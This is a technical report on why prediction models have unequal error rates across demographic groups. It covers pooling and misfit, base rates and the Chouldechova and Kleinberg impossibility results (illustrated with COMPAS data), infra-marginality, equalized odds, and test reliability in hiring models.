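| Linear model | Slope for A | Slope for B | Excess error in A | Excess error in B |
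|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| With the group attribute | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Group-blind, both groups weighted equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With the group attribute and its product with x | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

*Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme case in which one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. Even with the group attribute as an input, no linear model can be right more than half the time in both groups.

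They define the "cost of coupling" for a type of model as the most that using a separate model for each group could reduce the expected loss, compared with the best single model of that type, across all possible populations. The cost is at least 1/4 for linear regression, linear yes-or-no rules and decision trees of limited size. For the yes-or-no rules, this means that in some population separate models would lower the overall error rate by at least 25 percentage points. This is a worst case, and the gain on ordinary datasets may be much smaller. A decision tree of unlimited size has no such cost when all the features are yes-or-no, because it can branch on the group and then grow a separate tree for each.

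A rigid model can also fit the larger group better when both groups follow the same relation. Chen and colleagues point out that a linear model approximates a curve well only over a small range. If risk rises slowly until age 60 and steeply after that, a straight line fitted mostly to younger people will underestimate the risk of the oldest. A more flexible model would correct this without using group membership as an input.

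### When other features reveal the group

A flexible model can often do without the group attribute. Take all the people with the same features x. Let π be group B's share of them, and let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the outcome in the two groups. The optimal group-blind estimate is

(1 − π)p_A + πp_B

The model's prediction is off by π|p_A − p_B| for members of group A and by (1 − π)|p_A − p_B| for members of group B. The arithmetic is the same as for the pooled slope, except that π is now group B's share of people with the same features rather than of the whole population.

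With the earlier probabilities of 0.7 in group A and 0.4 in group B, the estimate is 0.67 if 10% of the people with these features belong to group B, which is far too high for that group. If 99% do, the estimate is 0.403. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when the features nearly always reveal the group, the optimal group-blind prediction is almost the same as the optimal prediction with the group attribute.

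Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, derive how much separate models can help the worse-off group compared with the best group-blind model. The benefit is greatest when the groups have similar features but different probabilities of the outcome given those features. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, separate models reduce the worse-off group's average distance from the true probability by half the average difference between the groups' probabilities. For example, if the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, the best single prediction is 0.55, which is off by 0.15 for both groups. More data or a different type of group-blind model would not reduce this error. Separate models bring no benefit if the groups have no feature values in common.

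These results assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, escaping misfit can mean more sampling variance.

The benefit of including the attribute varies with the task. Pfohl and colleagues trained models on US census data with and without race and ethnicity. Including the attribute improved predictions of who has public health insurance for nearly every group, but it made little difference to predictions of who earns more than $50,000. Miscalibration within groups appeared to be minor for both outcomes. In the income task, it affected people recorded as "Other". Fitting a separate model for each group corrected it, but adding the attribute as an input did not. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the model with the attribute may have fitted this group poorly because the data contained relatively few of its members.

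### Women and men with the same COMPAS score

A well-known example of a missing attribute is sex, which the COMPAS risk tool does not take into account. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) compared women and men in Broward County, Florida, who had the same COMPAS score. At a score of seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and this two-point gap held across the range of scores. A court that detained everyone above a certain score would therefore detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

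Even a simple linear model can represent a roughly constant shift between women and men if sex is one of its inputs. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved this practice because it makes the estimates more accurate. The defendant had objected on due process grounds, and the court did not decide whether the practice violates equal protection.

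The COMPAS comparison is strong evidence of miscalibration, but we can't infer from it which sex has the higher error rates. Overstating women's risk raises their FPR and lowers their FNR compared with a calibrated score at the same threshold. Women's lower rate of reoffending has the opposite effects, so their FPR could still be below men's.

### Adding the attribute

A similar dispute in medicine is about whether risk models should include race. Manski (2021), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, concludes that leaving race out would harm patients of all races, because more accurate risk estimates allow better treatment decisions. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2023), in *Race Corrections in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities*, examine one reason the relation between features and outcome might differ by race. Hospitals document family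 history of cancer less reliably for Black patients, so the recorded history may predict cancer less well for them, and a model that includes race can weight it differently. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, the study's experimental calculators flagged fewer Black participants as high-risk when race was left out.

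Other features may make race unnecessary if they account for the differences between groups. The PREVENT equations for heart disease omit race but include kidney health, diabetes and zip code. An opinion piece, Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), calls them highly accurate and notes that they draw on data from 6 million patients. But high overall accuracy would not show that the features account for group differences, because a model can be accurate on average and miscalibrated for a minority.

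Dwork and colleagues note that the law in some jurisdictions prohibits using a different model, or even different weights, for members of a protected group in tasks such as hiring.

### The cost of separate models

Separate models remove the misfit that comes from pooling, but each one has fewer examples to learn from. In the earlier case of 20 features and 1,000 examples, 100 of them from group B, suppose that the features are unrelated and have a variance of 1, that each slope differs between the groups by 0.1, and that σ² is 1. The pooled model's excess squared error in group B is about 0.18, of which 0.16 is misfit. A separate model has no misfit, but estimating its 20 slopes and intercept from 100 examples adds about 0.21. The pooled model is therefore slightly better for group B, despite its misfit. With 10,000 examples in the same proportions, the pooled model's excess error falls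 only to 0.16, while the separate model's falls to 0.02.

In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that fitting a separate model to each group raised the error rates of both, because each model had fewer examples and couldn't learn from the other group. They give no figures, but the result suggests that pooling caused less error in their data. The groups may still differ in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

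A compromise between separate models and one pooled model is to train each group's model partly on the other group's data. Dwork and colleagues train a model for each group on that group's examples at full weight and everyone else's at a reduced weight. A weight of zero gives separate models and a weight of one gives a pooled model, and they choose the value that predicts best on held-out data. They tried the method with linear regression on 45 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature in place of a sensitive attribute. Compared with a group-blind model, it reduced the error on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. Separate models trained only on their own group's examples did clearly worse on a number of datasets than one model with the attribute as an input. Most of the groups were not demographic, so these results are better evidence about the method than about how much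 demographic groups differ.

Ustun and colleagues split the data only where splitting appears to harm no group. They require that each group's model be at least as accurate for that group as the pooled model and as any other group's model. Their method starts from the pooled model and splits the data by one attribute at a time, such as sex and then age. It then discards any set of models with a significant violation of either requirement on held-out data. The number of examples needed to guarantee the requirements grows with the inverse square of the accuracy advantage, so halving the advantage quadruples the number needed.

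They compared this selective method with fitting a separate logistic regression to each group, where a group is a combination of attributes. In the table, "widest gap" is the largest difference in overall error between any two groups. Changes are relative to a pooled model.

| Dataset | Groups | One model per group: violations | One model per group: change in widest gap | Selective method: number of models | Selective method: change in widest gap |
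|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 12 | 1 | +0.4 points | 9 | +1.9 points |
| Sleep apnoea | 6 | 0 | +12.5 points | 2 | −6.8 points |
| COMPAS, any arrest | 6 | 3 | +1.0 points | 2 | −2.6 points |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 6 | 0 | −14.0 points | 6 | −8.4 points |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 | 0.0 points | 4 | +0.8 points |

The selective method had no significant violations on the test data. On sleep apnoea, it raised accuracy by 30.8 points for the group that gained most. But it narrowed the widest gap on only three of the five datasets, and fitting a separate model for each group narrowed it on only one. Separate models can improve predictions for every group and still widen the gap if the groups that already had better predictions gain more. The selective method also fits its linear models by minimising the number of errors directly, not by logistic regression, so the comparison doesn't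 isolate the effect of splitting.

### Unlike populations in one category

A separate model for group B works only if the members of group B resemble each other. Suppose the slope of 2 in the first example is an average of 1.5 for four fifths of group B and 4 for the rest.

| Part of group B | True slope | Excess error, pooled model (slope 1.1) | Excess error, group B's own model (slope 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
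| Four fifths | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| One fifth | 4 | 8.41 | 4.00 |
| All of group B | 2 on average | 1.81 | 1.00 |

Fitting a separate model to group B nearly halves the group's average excess error but increases the error for most of its members. The people this model fits worst make up 2% of the whole population, and an audit that reports a single figure for group B would not show how badly it fits them. To fit them well, the model would need enough examples of them in particular. A broader category contains more relations, so learning them all takes more data.

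Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, looked for such hidden differences in 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. They divided four broad categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and White) into 26 narrower groups. They evaluated two existing clinical scores and three logistic regressions, which predicted admission to hospital, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours.

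Performance often varied more within the broad categories than between them. The model for hospital admission scored lower for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, and higher for Salvadoran patients, on a measure that combines PPV with the share of positive cases found. Brazilian patients, whom the dataset classes as White, had worse predictions than White patients overall for all three outcomes. Only 820 of the 126,000 White patients were Brazilian, so they barely affect the overall figure for White patients.

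After correcting for the number of comparisons, Movva and colleagues found that, for the logistic regressions, at least one narrow group differed significantly from its broad category in FPR in all 12 combinations of outcome and category. The same was true of FNR in 8 combinations and of AUC in 6. These differences don't all come from fitting one relation to groups that differ. Outcome rates, features and the relation between features and outcomes all varied across the narrow groups, and a difference in risk distributions alone can change the FPR. A more flexible model, built from many decision trees, ranked patients much as logistic regression did, so the rigidity of logistic regression is probably not the main problem.

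### Searching for poorly served subgroups

Even 26 groups may not capture the relevant division, which could depend on several features at once. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, therefore search for subgroups without defining them in advance. They apply their "unfairness tree" to a finished model in five steps.

1. It sorts the patients by one characteristic, such as age.
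2. Moving up the order, it compares the share of all deaths so far with the share of all predicted risk so far. In a model that is calibrated at every age, the two shares rise together. The largest difference between them is the test statistic.
3. It shuffles the data 500 times to see how large a difference chance would produce.
4. It repeats this for every characteristic and splits the patients on the one with the strongest evidence of miscalibration, at the value where the difference is largest.
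5. It applies the same procedure to each part, and stops when no characteristic passes the significance test or the tree is five levels deep.

Because the method compares shares, it finds errors that vary between patients. A model that overstated everyone's risk by 20% would pass.

In simulations with 1,000 patients and no miscalibration, the tree made a false split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It detected strong miscalibration 94% of the time but identified the variables responsible for small miscalibration only 6% of the time.

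Neher and Wolfson then applied the method to 30,510 heart attack patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in the early 1990s. They fitted six models of death within 30 days to a fifth of the patients, searched for subgroups in three fifths and checked the findings on the rest. Two of the models used only age and Killip class, a grading of heart failure. The other four used 17 predictors and included a random forest. Since the patients received different drugs, they estimated what would have happened to each patient on streptokinase, the older drug.

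All six models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82, but all made systematic errors for some subgroups. The fullest logistic regression underestimated the risk of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had a long time to relief and no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overestimated the risk of 5,993 US patients without several signs of a severe heart attack. Age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class repeatedly defined subgroups across models, and most subgroups involved three or more characteristics.

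The two simplest models tended to have more subgroups with extreme errors, as we would expect if a model's rigidity makes it fit some groups poorly. The errors were more moderate in the richer models but did not disappear. The errors estimated for the subgroups correlated strongly with their errors in held-out patients, so they are not merely products of the search. Neher and Wolfson still treat the size of each error as exploratory, because the method selects the subgroups where the errors look largest.

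### Miscalibration that more data doesn't remove

If pooling causes a gap, the model should be miscalibrated within the minority even when it is calibrated for the whole population. In the first example, someone with a prediction of 1.1 has an expected outcome of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The average over both groups is 1.1, so checking calibration across the whole population would not reveal the error. In group B, high predictions are too low and low predictions are too high. Checking calibration in a broad category can miss errors in the same way if the category mixes people whose risk the model overstates with people whose risk it understates.

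The errors should also recur when we retrain the model on new samples. If the model overstates a group's risk near the threshold, the group's false positive rate rises, as it does for women under COMPAS, and if it understates the risk, the false negative rate rises.

If the dataset grows while each group's share stays the same, the gap in error between the groups should level off above zero. Giving the minority more weight should narrow the gap but increase the majority's error. A model that can fit a different relation for each group should reduce the minority's error without increasing the majority's, provided there are enough examples to estimate how the relations differ.

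## The groups have different base rates

If the outcome is more common in one group, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) will usually differ between the groups, even when a model has none of the faults described so far.

The best-known example is COMPAS. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the US newsroom ProPublica, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. The analysis counted any score above 4, on a scale of 1 to 10, as a prediction of a new arrest.

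| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Score above 4 | 59% | 35% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Overall error | 36% | 33% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high score. ProPublica saw this as evidence of bias. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups, as the PPVs show. The two sides disagreed mainly about which measure should be equal across groups.

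### An identity that ties the rates together

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that FPR, FNR and PPV cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ. The proof starts with a group of N people with base rate p.

1. In this group, pN people have the outcome. The model finds all but the false negatives, which makes (1 − FNR) × pN true positives.
2. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive.
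3. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the FPR.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any set of yes-or-no predictions, because it only rearranges the definitions. The base rate enters as the odds p/(1 − p), which are 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Suppose that the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR 0.35 in both groups. Then

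FPR for Black defendants = 1.04 × 0.67 × 0.65 = 45%

FPR for white defendants = 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.65 = 28%

The difference in base rates alone produces a gap of 17 points. ProPublica's figures were 45% and 23%, a gap of 21 points. The real gap is wider because the false negative rates were also unequal. COMPAS missed 48% of the white defendants who had a new arrest and only 28% of the Black defendants who did.

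A developer who cannot change the base rates can choose which of the three rates to leave unequal. The table shows the result of equalising two of the three at a time, with the base rates kept at 51% and 39%.

| Equal in both groups | FPR, Black / white | FNR, Black / white | PPV, Black / white |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 45% / 28% | 35% / 35% | 60% / 60% |
| PPV and FPR | 28% / 28% | 60% / 35% | 60% / 60% |
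| FPR and FNR | 35% / 35% | 35% / 35% | 66% / 54% |

Chouldechova calculates that, in the COMPAS data, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of white defendants while also equalising the positive predictive values would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. In some cases it may be better to let the predictive values differ, since even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates. Changing the cut-off for everyone doesn't help. The gaps in both error rates are also large at a cut-off of 7, which some critics thought ProPublica should have used instead of 4.

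Differences in the defendants' recorded characteristics account for part of the FPR gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. The remaining difference could have a cause other than base rates, but base rates may still differ between Black and white defendants who are alike in these four respects, and COMPAS also uses answers to a questionnaire.

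### What calibration rules out

Northpointe defended COMPAS on the basis of its PPV, while others pointed to its calibration. The two properties are easy to confuse. In a shorter version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016) took calibration to imply equal PPVs, but the later version notes that it does not always do so. If everyone with a "yes" prediction has a score of either 0.6 or 0.9, the group with a larger share of these people at 0.9 will have a higher PPV, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

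Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, without a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

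According to their theorem, a score can meet all three only if the features allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. To see why, let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. In a group with calibrated scores, the average score equals the base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, so the predictions are perfect.

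In the made-up table at the start of this report, people with the outcome had a lower average score in group B than in group A. If both averages had been 0.64, calibration would have required people without the outcome to average 0.09 in group B and 0.36 in group A.

The exception for equal base rates does not guarantee equal errors. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score meets all three conditions, but that score cannot distinguish between people. More informative scores can still have unequal errors, as they do for some groups with similar base rates in intensive care.

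The theorem applies to any way of producing scores, including human judgement, whether or not the group attribute is an input. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

However, the theorem is about average scores, so FPRs and FNRs can still be equal at a particular threshold. Suppose that the base rate is 50% in one group and 40% in another, each with 1,000 people, and that the FPR and FNR are 20% in both. In the first group, 400 of the 500 people with a "yes" prediction have the outcome, so their calibrated score is 0.80. In the second group, it is 320 of 440, or 0.73. People with a "no" prediction have scores of 0.20 in the first group and 0.14 in the second. These scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 0.5 produces no gap in either error rate. People with the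 outcome still have different average scores, as the theorem requires, with 0.68 in the first group and 0.61 in the second. So different base rates make gaps in FPR and FNR likely at a given threshold, but not certain.

### One threshold and two risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel explain the gaps between groups by their risk distributions. A group's base rate is the mean of its risk distribution, so two groups with different base rates have different distributions whatever features the model uses. The distribution and the threshold together determine the FPR, the FNR and the PPV.

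A made-up example with four levels of risk gives figures close to ProPublica's. Each person's score is their true probability, and the threshold is 0.5 for everyone.

| True probability | Prediction | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | no | 10% | 37% |
| 0.40 | no | 31% | 28% |
| 0.55 | yes | 35% | 28% |
| 0.75 | yes | 24% | 7% |

| | Group A | Black defendants | Group B | White defendants |
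|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.7% | 51.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |
| FPR | 45.0% | 44.9% | 23.6% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 27.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.1% | 63.0% | 59.0% | 59.1% |

In this example, nobody's risk is overstated and everyone with the same risk gets the same prediction, so we can't infer miscalibration or a double standard from the published error rates alone. The example doesn't prove that COMPAS works this way, since other scores and thresholds could lead to the same rates.

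Whether two groups face the same standard depends on how people close to the threshold are treated. Error rates also depend on people far from the threshold, so they can differ even when the standard is the same. This general problem is called infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates it with traffic stops. In its hypothetical example, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone with a chance of at least 10%, they will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The lower success rate could suggest that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, even though the threshold is the same for both groups.

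Search and success rates can even suggest bias against the wrong group. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. The threshold for searching is lower for red drivers in one situation (30% against 35%) and lower for blue drivers in the other (25% against 30%). Someone who saw only the search and success rates could not tell which group the officers were treating more harshly.

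Equalising an error rate between groups with different risk distributions generally requires different thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted their own model of arrests for violent offences to the Broward County data, where 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants were arrested for such an offence. If 25% is the best threshold for detention, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to raise it to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but only this order fits its explanation.) A court would then detain some white defendants with a risk of 20% and release some Black defendants with a risk of 30%. If most victims live in the same community as the offender, the more lenient threshold for Black defendants could harm Black communities too.

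Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, measure how far a model departs from a single standard. They calculate the share of people whose decisions would change if a single threshold were applied to everyone's true probabilities. In their experiments, this share was lower for more accurate models, while constraints that equalise rates between groups often increased it. The true probabilities are unknown in real data, so they substituted estimates from a model that used all the available features. Those features limit how accurate the estimates can be.

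### Which group gets which error

The group with more of the outcome will generally have the higher FPR and the lower FNR. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, sets out when this has to happen. It follows from the definitions that

1 − FNR = PPV × (share of the group with a "yes" prediction) / p

A group's FNR is therefore low if its "yes" predictions are reliable or if the model makes many of them relative to the group's base rate. Reich proves that the group with the lower base rate can have an FNR as low as the other group's only if at least one of these conditions holds:

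- It makes up a larger share of the people with a "yes" prediction than of the people with the outcome.
- Its predictions are more accurate, in the sense that its PPV is at least as high and its "no" predictions are more often correct.

For the group to also have an FPR at least as high as the other group's, the condition on its share of "yes" predictions must hold, even with more accurate predictions.

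White defendants in the COMPAS data meet neither condition. They make up 34% of the Black and white defendants with a new arrest but only 28% of those with a high score, and their PPV is lower than that of Black defendants, so their FNR had to be higher. In the earlier example with equal error rates, the group with the lower base rate made up 44% of the people with the outcome and received 47% of the "yes" predictions.

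Reich uses a model of lending to explain why the group with the lower base rate rarely gets so many "yes" predictions. Each applicant has some ability to repay, a, and the lender's score is the best estimate of it from financial data. The lender doesn't see group membership, but the financial data account for the average difference between the groups. The expected score of an applicant with ability a is then

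(1 − γ)μ + γa

where μ is the average ability in the applicant's group and γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. Uncertainty pulls everyone's score towards the group's average, even though the lender is group-blind. With γ = 0.5 and group averages of 0 and −1, applicants with an ability of 1 have an expected score of 0.5 in one group and 0 in the other.

Suppose that ability is normally distributed in each group and that anyone with an ability above 0 would repay. With the averages above and the variances Reich uses (1 for the score and 1 for the error), the base rates of repayment are 50% and 24%. We can then calculate the error rates at two cut-offs.

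| Lender approves scores above | FPR, higher / lower base rate | FNR, higher / lower base rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 71% / 38% | 2.5% / 12% |
| 1 (strict) | 2.5% / 0.3% | 71% / 91% |

For each type of error, the same group has the higher rate at both cut-offs. The gap in false positive rates is wide when the lender is lenient, and the gap in false negative rates is wide when the lender is strict.

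Reich found the same pattern in US survey data. A logistic regression used only total assets, total debt and monthly income to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. About 93% of people with education beyond high school paid, compared with 89% of people without it. At every cut-off, the less educated group had a lower FPR and a higher FNR.

The harmful errors here are false negatives, which deny loans to people who would have repaid them, whereas with COMPAS they are false positives. In both cases, they are more common in the group with the worse average record.

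If base rates are the main cause of an error gap, the group with the higher FPR should have the lower FNR, and the scores should be calibrated within groups. Neither more data nor averaging over retrained models should remove the gaps. A group with both a higher FPR and a higher FNR would need a different or additional explanation.

### Whether a gap is a sign of worse information

A model with a high error rate for one group may have poorer information about that group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) bases an argument for requiring equal error rates on this suspicion. It proposes a standard called equalized odds, which requires the FPR and the FNR each to be the same in every group.

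To meet this standard, a developer must choose a combination of FPR and FNR that the model can achieve in every group. The group whose outcomes are hardest to predict then limits the model's performance for everyone. A bank that wants better predictions has to collect better features or more data for that group. Without the standard, it could settle for a model that works well only for the majority. Hardt and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of poor predictions from the group to the decision maker.

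Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a higher false positive rate for one group need not mean that the model has worse information about that group. In their model of violent offences, the AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the model ranked people by risk about equally well in both groups. The false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants.

They then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse. They combined low-risk and high-risk defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone the average risk of their group. The scores stayed calibrated but moved towards the overall average of 21%, so more of them fell below the 25% threshold. By the time the FPR for Black defendants had fallen to that of white defendants, the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The few Black defendants still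 above the threshold were no longer the riskiest.

This works only because the average risk was below the threshold. With a threshold of 15%, moving everyone towards 21% would have raised the FPR. Discarding information also equalises only one error rate, and it makes the model miss more high-risk defendants. So the example is a strong objection to judging a model by its FPR alone, but a weaker one to equalized odds, which also restricts the FNR.

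An example by Hardt and colleagues supports the reply more directly. Two groups of equal size have base rates of 88% and 12%. The same feature predicts the outcome equally well in both, with an AUC of 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5 on the optimal score, the FPR is 50% in the first group and 2% in the second, and the FNRs are the reverse. A different threshold for each group would equalise both rates without any new information.

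They use this example to show a limit of audits. The optimal score might combine a person's group with a feature such as a driving record. Or it might consist of a single feature, such as income, that predicts the outcome directly and happens to be higher in one group. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second. But the joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes can be identical in the two cases, so no test based only on those variables can tell them apart.

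The incentive that Hardt and colleagues describe therefore targets the worse-served group only when the model separates people with the outcome from people without it better in one group than in another. When the model separates them equally well in both groups, as it nearly did in Broward County, the requirement gives a developer a reason to improve predictions for everyone, but no particular reason to start with the group that has the higher FPR.

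COMPAS also ranks Black and white defendants about equally well. ProPublica found that the risk categories put two defendants in the right order 62.3% of the time for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants. In another test, white defendants in the high-risk category were 3.6 times as likely to have a new arrest as those in the low-risk category, compared with 3.0 times for Black defendants, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

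An error rate can also change because different people enter the data. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences, and that most of the new defendants are Black people with a low risk of violence, whom courts release before trial. Suppose courts had been detaining 45 of 100 Black defendants who would not have committed a violent crime. If the policy adds 50 more such defendants and the courts release them all, the FPR falls from 45% to 30%, even though the same 45 people are still detained and 50 more people now face criminal charges.

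*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example in which no group is obviously harmed by poor information. The researchers estimated the risk of diabetes for 18,000 people in a US health survey from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Earlier research suggests that screening is worthwhile for people with a risk above 1.5%. At that threshold, the model recommends screening for 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. The false negative rate is 1.7% for white patients and below 0.1% for Asian patients, because a larger share of the white patients with diabetes had a low estimated risk.

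Both groups would have an FNR of 0.7% if the thresholds were 2.5% for Asian patients and 0.9% for white patients. But then an Asian patient with a 2% risk would miss a worthwhile test, and a white patient with a 1% risk would take one that isn't worthwhile. As Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue, some people in both groups would be worse off. Their argument depends on 1.5% being the right threshold for everyone, which may not be true if a missed diagnosis or the test is worse for some patients than for others.

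The rewritten journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which Corbett-Davies and Goel published with three co-authors in 2023, broadens the objection. It concludes that formal fairness constraints typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that another policy would serve all the relevant goals better.

### How much of a gap base rates explain

The identity constrains the FPR, FNR and PPV jointly, but the size of each gap also depends on how accurate the predictions are and where the threshold is. With the same base rates of 51% and 39%, a much better model with a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1 in both groups would have FPRs of 10% and 6%, a gap of 4 points instead of 17. Different base rates cause gaps only when predictions are uncertain, which is why perfect prediction is an exception to the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

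Better information doesn't always narrow the gaps between groups, however. When Corbett-Davies and Goel degraded the scores for Black defendants, the FPR gap closed, so improving those scores again would reopen it. Reich added information only for less educated people, the group with the lower base rate of repayment, including data on food security, family structure and participation in social programmes. This reduced the mean squared error for that group from 0.098 to 0.092 and, at many cut-offs, identified more of the people who would repay. At lenient cut-offs it could identify fewer, because more precise scores are more spread out and some applicants who used to clear a low cut-off then fall below it.

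The recorded base rates may also be wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica put together its two-year data inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the FPR and FNR, because each covers only people with the same recorded outcome, but it inflated the PPV. If we put the corrected rate into the identity and leave the FPR and FNR unchanged, the overall PPV falls from 61% to about 52%. The base rates of 51% and 39% come from the same data, so they are probably too high as well. Even the corrected data would not measure offending, since police don't arrest everyone who commits an offence.

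Even when scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, base rates may not fully explain a gap in error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from zip codes alone and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated within both groups. If Black applicants also tend to live in zip codes with more defaults, the bank can reject nearly all of them, including many who would have repaid. The gap in error rates would look like a consequence of base rates, but the bank could have avoided much of it by using information it already had.

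## The features say less about one group

The bank that used only zip codes ignored information it already had. In other cases the information is missing or inaccurate, more often for one group than another. Members of that group may have short credit histories, incomplete medical records or test results that depend more on luck. Random error and missing values in a model's inputs are called feature noise. More noise in one group usually means more irreducible error for that group. Chen and colleagues proved that when irreducible error differs between groups, an optimal prediction cannot have equal errors.

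### A test that is less reliable for one group

Economists worked out the effects of unequal noise in a model of hiring. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, built on a version that Edmund Phelps had published in 1972. An employer wants to know an applicant's quality, q, but sees only a test result, y = q + u, where u is random error with a mean of zero. The test's reliability, γ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from quality:

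γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

If quality and error are normally distributed, the best estimate of an applicant's quality is

score = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × y

The less reliable the test, the closer the score stays to the group's average. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups, and the test's reliability is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. An applicant with a test result of 2 then gets a score of 1.6 in group A and 1.0 in group B.

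The scores have variance γ, so they are less spread out than true quality, especially in group B. In each group, 15.9% of applicants have a true quality above 1, but only 13.2% of group A and 7.9% of group B score above 1.

Suppose the job requires a quality above 1 and the employer hires everyone with a score above 1. An applicant with a score of exactly 1 has an even chance of being good enough, whichever group they belong to, so no other cut-off would lead to fewer errors in either group. The table gives the error rates for this job and for two less demanding ones.

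| Required quality, also the cut-off | Hired, A / B | FNR, A / B | FPR, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2% / 7.9% | 35.6% / 67.3% | 3.5% / 3.2% |
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 14.8% / 25.0% | 14.8% / 25.0% |
| −1 | 86.8% / 92.1% | 3.5% / 3.2% | 35.6% / 67.3% |

When the employer hires only the best, it rejects two thirds of the qualified applicants in group B, because few of them score far enough above the average. When it turns away only the worst, the same narrow spread of scores helps group B, and the employer hires two thirds of its unqualified applicants, compared with about a third of group A's. Group B has the higher overall error at every cut-off, but its FNR and FPR are both clearly higher only when the cut-off is near the middle.

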